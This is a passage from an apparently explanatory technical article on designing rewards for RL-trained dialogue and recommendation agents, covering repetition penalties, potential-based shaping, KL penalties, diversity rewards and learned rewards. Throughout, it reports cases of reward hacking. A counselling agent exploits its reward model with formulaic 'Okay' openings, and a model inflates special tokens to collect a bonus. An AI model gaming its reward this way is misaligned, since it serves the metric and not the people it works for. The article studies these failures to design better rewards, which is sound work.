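| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

In counselling, the score that rose most, from 2.52 to 3.66, was for natural communication without repeated phrases or formulaic structure. The language model that proposed the penalties also graded this benchmark, but the overall gap was similar with a different grader (3.59 against 4.05 late in training).

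The method can act only once a habit has appeared. The share of "Okay" replies grew just as fast with Dynalize until a penalty explicitly covered it. Its version for whole conversations, where the agent writes up to four replies, also has a gap because it applies a 0.5 penalty once per habit, however many replies show it. Opening all four replies with "Okay" is therefore penalized no more than opening one that way, even though Baldo and colleagues consider a single "Okay" harmless. To discourage repetition between turns, the penalty should apply to every use after the first.

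### Paying a bonus once, or only on acceptance

A penalty has to outweigh whatever the repeated behaviour earns, so it is often simpler to stop rewarding repeats. *ATLAS* (2026) rewards a model for producing special tokens meant to support its reasoning about images. When this bonus had no limit and there was no penalty for overuse, the model produced up to 18.7 of these tokens per response to collect the bonus, and its accuracy on one benchmark was 47.0% instead of 51.3%.

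Suppose the designer of the film recommender awards the 5 points for informative wording only once per conversation. The table uses the other published values and assumes five turns, each recommending a film.

| Informativeness reward | Penalty for a repeat | Five templates | One template five times | Each repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 5 | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| Once per conversation | 5 | 10 | −10 | −4 |
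| Once per conversation | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

With the cap in place, the penalty that was too small before is large enough to make every repeat reduce the total reward. Without a penalty, varied and repeated wording still earn the same reward, so the cap removes the gain from repeating an informative word but gives the agent no reason to vary its sentences. The cap also means the agent earns nothing more for detail after the first informative reply, so it can use "[film] is a good one" for the other four turns. Rewarding each new fact avoids this problem.

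Under GRPO, a one-time bonus is also useful because it guides early training and then stops affecting the updates. Once every sampled conversation receives the bonus, subtracting the group average cancels it out.

If the agent gets a bonus only when the user accepts a recommendation, failed recommendations earn it nothing. However, this bonus is rare early in training, and its usefulness is limited by the quality of the simulated user. If the simulator accepts nearly every film, the agent again gets almost the same bonus whatever it recommends. The agent can also earn the bonus by recommending popular, safe titles, and if acceptance doesn't depend on the wording, the bonus does nothing to reduce stock phrases.

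### Potential-based shaping

A designer may still want to reward progress, such as learning what the user likes. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do this without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, which assigns a number to every state, and adds to each turn's reward

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after the turn. As Chu, Wang and Wang (2023) restate the theorem in *Multi-Objective Intrinsic Reward Learning for Conversational Recommender Systems*, this form is both sufficient and necessary for a guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

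To see why it is sufficient, add up the shaping rewards over a conversation of $T$ turns:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential to 0 at the end of the conversation, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. Starting the sum at a later turn leaves $-\Phi(s_t)$, which is the same for every action available at that turn, so shaping does not change which action is best.

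For example, let $\Phi$ be the number of user preferences the agent has learned, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Turn | Potential afterwards | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about genre and gets an answer | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Asks about length and gets an answer | 2 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Recommends a film, which the user rejects | 2 | −0.2 | −0.16 |
| Asks about genre again | 2 | −0.2 | −0.15 |
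| Recommends a film, which the user accepts | 0 (end) | −2.0 | −1.31 |
| Total | | | 0.00 |

The two useful questions earn a reward immediately, the repeated one does not, and the last turn returns the total to zero. This final reset is easy to leave out, but without it the total would be $0.9^5 \times 2 = 1.18$, and the agent could raise it by asking more questions whose answers don't help it choose a film.

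A flat bonus for each recommendation cannot be written as potential-based shaping. Potential-based shaping adds the same total reward to every conversation that starts in the same state, whereas a flat bonus $b$, without discounting, adds $b$ to a conversation with one recommendation and $4b$ to one with four. A designer could set $\Phi$ to $b$ times the number of recommendations so far, which would add $b$ for each one, but resetting $\Phi$ to zero at the end of the conversation would cancel the whole sum.

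The theorem concerns the best policy, which training may not find. With REINFORCE, if the algorithm counts the reward from each turn onward, shaping replaces $G_t$ with $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$, so the potential acts as a baseline. A good potential makes the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average direction, so the pull towards whichever phrase is already common remains. If the algorithm instead gives every turn the total reward for the whole conversation, shaping only adds a constant, which GRPO subtracts with the group average. Shaping helps more with methods that learn from one or a few turns at a time.

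Potential-based shaping also cannot create a preference for variety that the underlying reward lacks. If using five templates earns the same reward as using one, it still does after shaping. Suppose $\Phi$ is minus the number of repeats so far. Each repeat then subtracts a point when it happens, and resetting $\Phi$ to zero at the end of the dialogue adds all those points back. A repetition penalty is supposed to change which policy is best, so it belongs in the main reward.

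### Penalties for drifting from a reference model

Policy-gradient training tends to increase the lead of an already common phrase even over equally good ones. A penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the agent as it was before reinforcement learning, counteracts this. An early use in dialogue comes from Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They maximise

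$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r]}{c} - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, p)$$

where $p$ is the reference model and a larger $c$ makes the reward count for less. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from $p$. For a single word $a$, the objective becomes

$$\frac{r}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The middle term increases the reward for words that are likely under the reference model, and the last term increases it for words that the current policy rarely uses. Jaques and colleagues wanted the last term because dialogue systems tend to end up repeating a few replies.

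Their chatbots chose from 20,000 words and learned from recorded conversations between people and more than 40 earlier models. The rewards came from users' reactions, such as positive sentiment and longer conversations. In live chats with people, the method did significantly better than earlier ways of learning from fixed data. This result supports using the method as a safeguard in such training, but it is only indirect evidence about the method's effect on variety.

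The three-template example shows what the penalty should do. The policy that maximises the objective gives each template a probability proportional to $p \, e^{r/c}$, with $c = 2$ in the last column.

| Template | Reward | Before training | Without the penalty, once C is at 1% | Best policy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 50% | 78% | 62% |
| B | 6 | 30% | 21% | 37% |
| C | 0 | 20% | 1% | 1% |

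A and B keep their original ratio of five to three. The penalty preserves bad phrasings in the same way, so if the reference model often says "I hope you enjoy them!", the trained agent may keep saying it. The penalty also limits good phrasings that the reference model rarely uses. Template D, with a reward of 12 and an initial probability of 0.001, would reach only about 2%. Halving $c$ to 1 would raise that share to about a third, provided that training sampled D often enough.

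More recent evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. Removing it improved success and delayed collapse in RAGEN, but according to the proof for simple policies, training without it ends on a single option. Baldo and colleagues included a KL term in their training, and "Okay" still spread to most replies. The penalty discourages a model from concentrating on one phrase, but a large enough reward outweighs it.

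### Training the choice of act

A designer can also have the policy choose only dialogue acts and have a separate generator write the sentences, so that no reward can favour a particular phrase.

Results from the film recommender support this choice, since almost all of its gain in success came from training the component that selects films. Chu and colleagues go further. Their policy decides whether to ask about an attribute or recommend an item, and all the wording comes from fixed templates.

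Fixed templates are repetitive, so each act needs several. The system should remove a template from the candidates once the agent has used it, as SAPIENT does with questions. A language model can write more varied sentences but may repeat stock phrases of its own. The policy can still repeat acts, for instance by recommending at every turn, and the selector in the film recommender apparently settled on a narrower range of films. If users respond better to a certain kind of explanation, the policy can't learn to give it unless the designer makes that explanation a separate act.

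### Rewarding variety across conversations

A reward can discourage an agent from giving every user the same lines only if it compares responses across conversations or stages of training.

An entropy bonus is the oldest way to encourage variety, but it rewards unpredictability in general. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Not Past*, compared it with a more selective method, MEDS, on mathematics problems. MEDS stores signals from the model's internal layers for each wrong answer and groups similar errors on the same problem. It then deducts

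$$\min\big(\alpha \log(n+1),\; \beta\big)$$

from the reward of a wrong answer, where $n$ is the size of its group. With their usual values of $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the deduction reaches its maximum at seven similar errors. The table gives the average share of problems that each model solved at least once in 128 attempts.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
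| GRPO | 74.2% | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 73.8% | 80.3% | 77.6% |
| DAPO, a refinement of GRPO | 80.3% | 82.9% | 80.2% |
| DAPO with MEDS | 81.8% | 84.0% | 84.6% |

The entropy bonus slightly lowered this share for all three models. MEDS raised it, and also raised single-attempt accuracy by 0.9 to 5.9 percentage points over DAPO. Grouping the errors seems to matter. When Liu and colleagues put all errors into one group, the 7-billion-parameter model did worse than with no penalty, though only by a few tenths of a point. Even the best grouping matched a language model's judgement in just 61.2% of the pairs they checked.

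MEDS penalises only wrong answers, so it would not penalise a stock phrase that keeps succeeding. Liu and colleagues also describe a 2026 method by Hu and colleagues that groups responses by strategy and divides their advantages by the size of the group. This directly limits the growing lead of common phrases. In the earlier GRPO example, the five copies of template A would split an advantage of 0.38 instead of getting 0.38 each, and the two copies of B would split the same amount. Negative advantages should be left undivided, because otherwise training would barely discourage a common bad phrase. If all the samples use one template, the method has no rarer phrase to favour, and filtering prompts by reward variance, as in RAGEN-2, doesn't add one.

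A language model can also grade variety, but it must be given several responses together. Ahn and colleagues had a language model score each caption on diversity and four other qualities during training. They then used the same model to compare the finished systems, so the rise in its diversity score from 7.80 to 8.91 on one dataset is partly circular evidence of greater diversity.

Rewarding variety can make an agent choose odd words or recommend a worse film. It is safer to compare only the wording of replies, with names masked, and to reward variety only in replies that are already good.

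### Learning the reward for each question

Hand-set rewards are usually the same for every accepted attribute, although learning that a user likes pop narrows the choice much less than learning that they like punk. Chu and colleagues instead learn a separate reward for each action. Their method, CRSIRL, alternates between two steps. It trains the policy on the final success or failure plus the learned reward, then adjusts the learned reward so that the updated policy succeeds more often and in fewer turns.

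In a published conversation, a simulated user answers yes to a question about pop, but the learned reward for that question is −0.082. The user answers no to a question about vocalists, yet that question gets a small positive reward because the answer helps to identify the band. The questions about indie and punk, which describe the band best, get rewards of 0.167 and 0.224.

| Reward | Music, 33 attributes | Music, 8,438 attributes | Local businesses |
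|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set, best earlier system | 63.0% | 78.8% | 52.0% |
| Success or failure only | 72.4% | 88.2% | 59.8% |
| With the learned reward | 77.2% | 91.3% | 62.2% |

These are success rates within 15 turns, all with simulated users. Most of the improvement appeared with the reward for success or failure alone, so a designer should try removing the intermediate rewards before learning new ones. The comparison isn't clean, because the earlier systems also used different networks and training procedures.

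CRSIRL uses potential-based shaping in its second step. The paper gives the potential as $\log(\text{rank} + 1)$, where rank is the target item's place in the agent's list. If first place is best, moving the target from 100th to 10th lowers the potential from 4.6 to 2.4, so the formula penalises progress. The code presumably uses the opposite sign. The method also can't compute the shaping until the agent has found the target, so failed conversations get none. The total shaping reward therefore depends on whether the agent succeeds, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy is unchanged.

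The learned reward favors success and short conversations but does not account for variety. Giving it too much weight lowered performance, which Chu and colleagues attribute to errors in its estimates.

### Learning the reward from people

A reward learned from people's judgements can capture qualities that a designer can't write down, but such a reward also produced the counselling agent's "Okay". Baldo and colleagues tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 preference pairs to its original 30,000 or so. Each new pair contrasted a good reply with one that showed a habit the policy had exploited. The policy trained on the new reward model still got worse on the benchmark as its reward rose, and most of the habits it developed were new. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences didn't predict this decline, since it was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after. Letting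 the policy continue its own conversations, so that the reward model's input included the earlier replies, didn't prevent the decline either.

Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google tested a learned reward on users of a large content platform (*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*). Their system recommends items but does not hold conversations. The existing reward measured engagement, such as time spent on an item, but people who finish the same share of an item can differ widely in satisfaction. Surveys measure satisfaction directly, but only about 2% of users respond, so the team trained a network to predict the probability that a user would rate an item 4 or 5 out of 5.

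They multiply the engagement reward by this probability if it exceeds 0.75 and set the reward to zero otherwise. The threshold mattered. Multiplying by the probability alone reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. In live experiments lasting more than a month, the version with the threshold had these effects compared with a reward for engagement alone:

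| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfying engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The first two measures depend on predictions of satisfaction from a second model, separate from the one in the reward. But both models predict survey answers, and people may be more likely to answer when they are happy. The likes, dislikes and dismissals are better evidence, because they are users' own actions and the reward did not include them.

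Because of the threshold, a small prediction error can also remove or restore an item's whole reward. This reward could miss repetition because each survey covers only one item. A dialogue designer who borrows the method should ask users about the whole conversation, since a user can like all five films and still be tired of hearing each one called "a good comedy".
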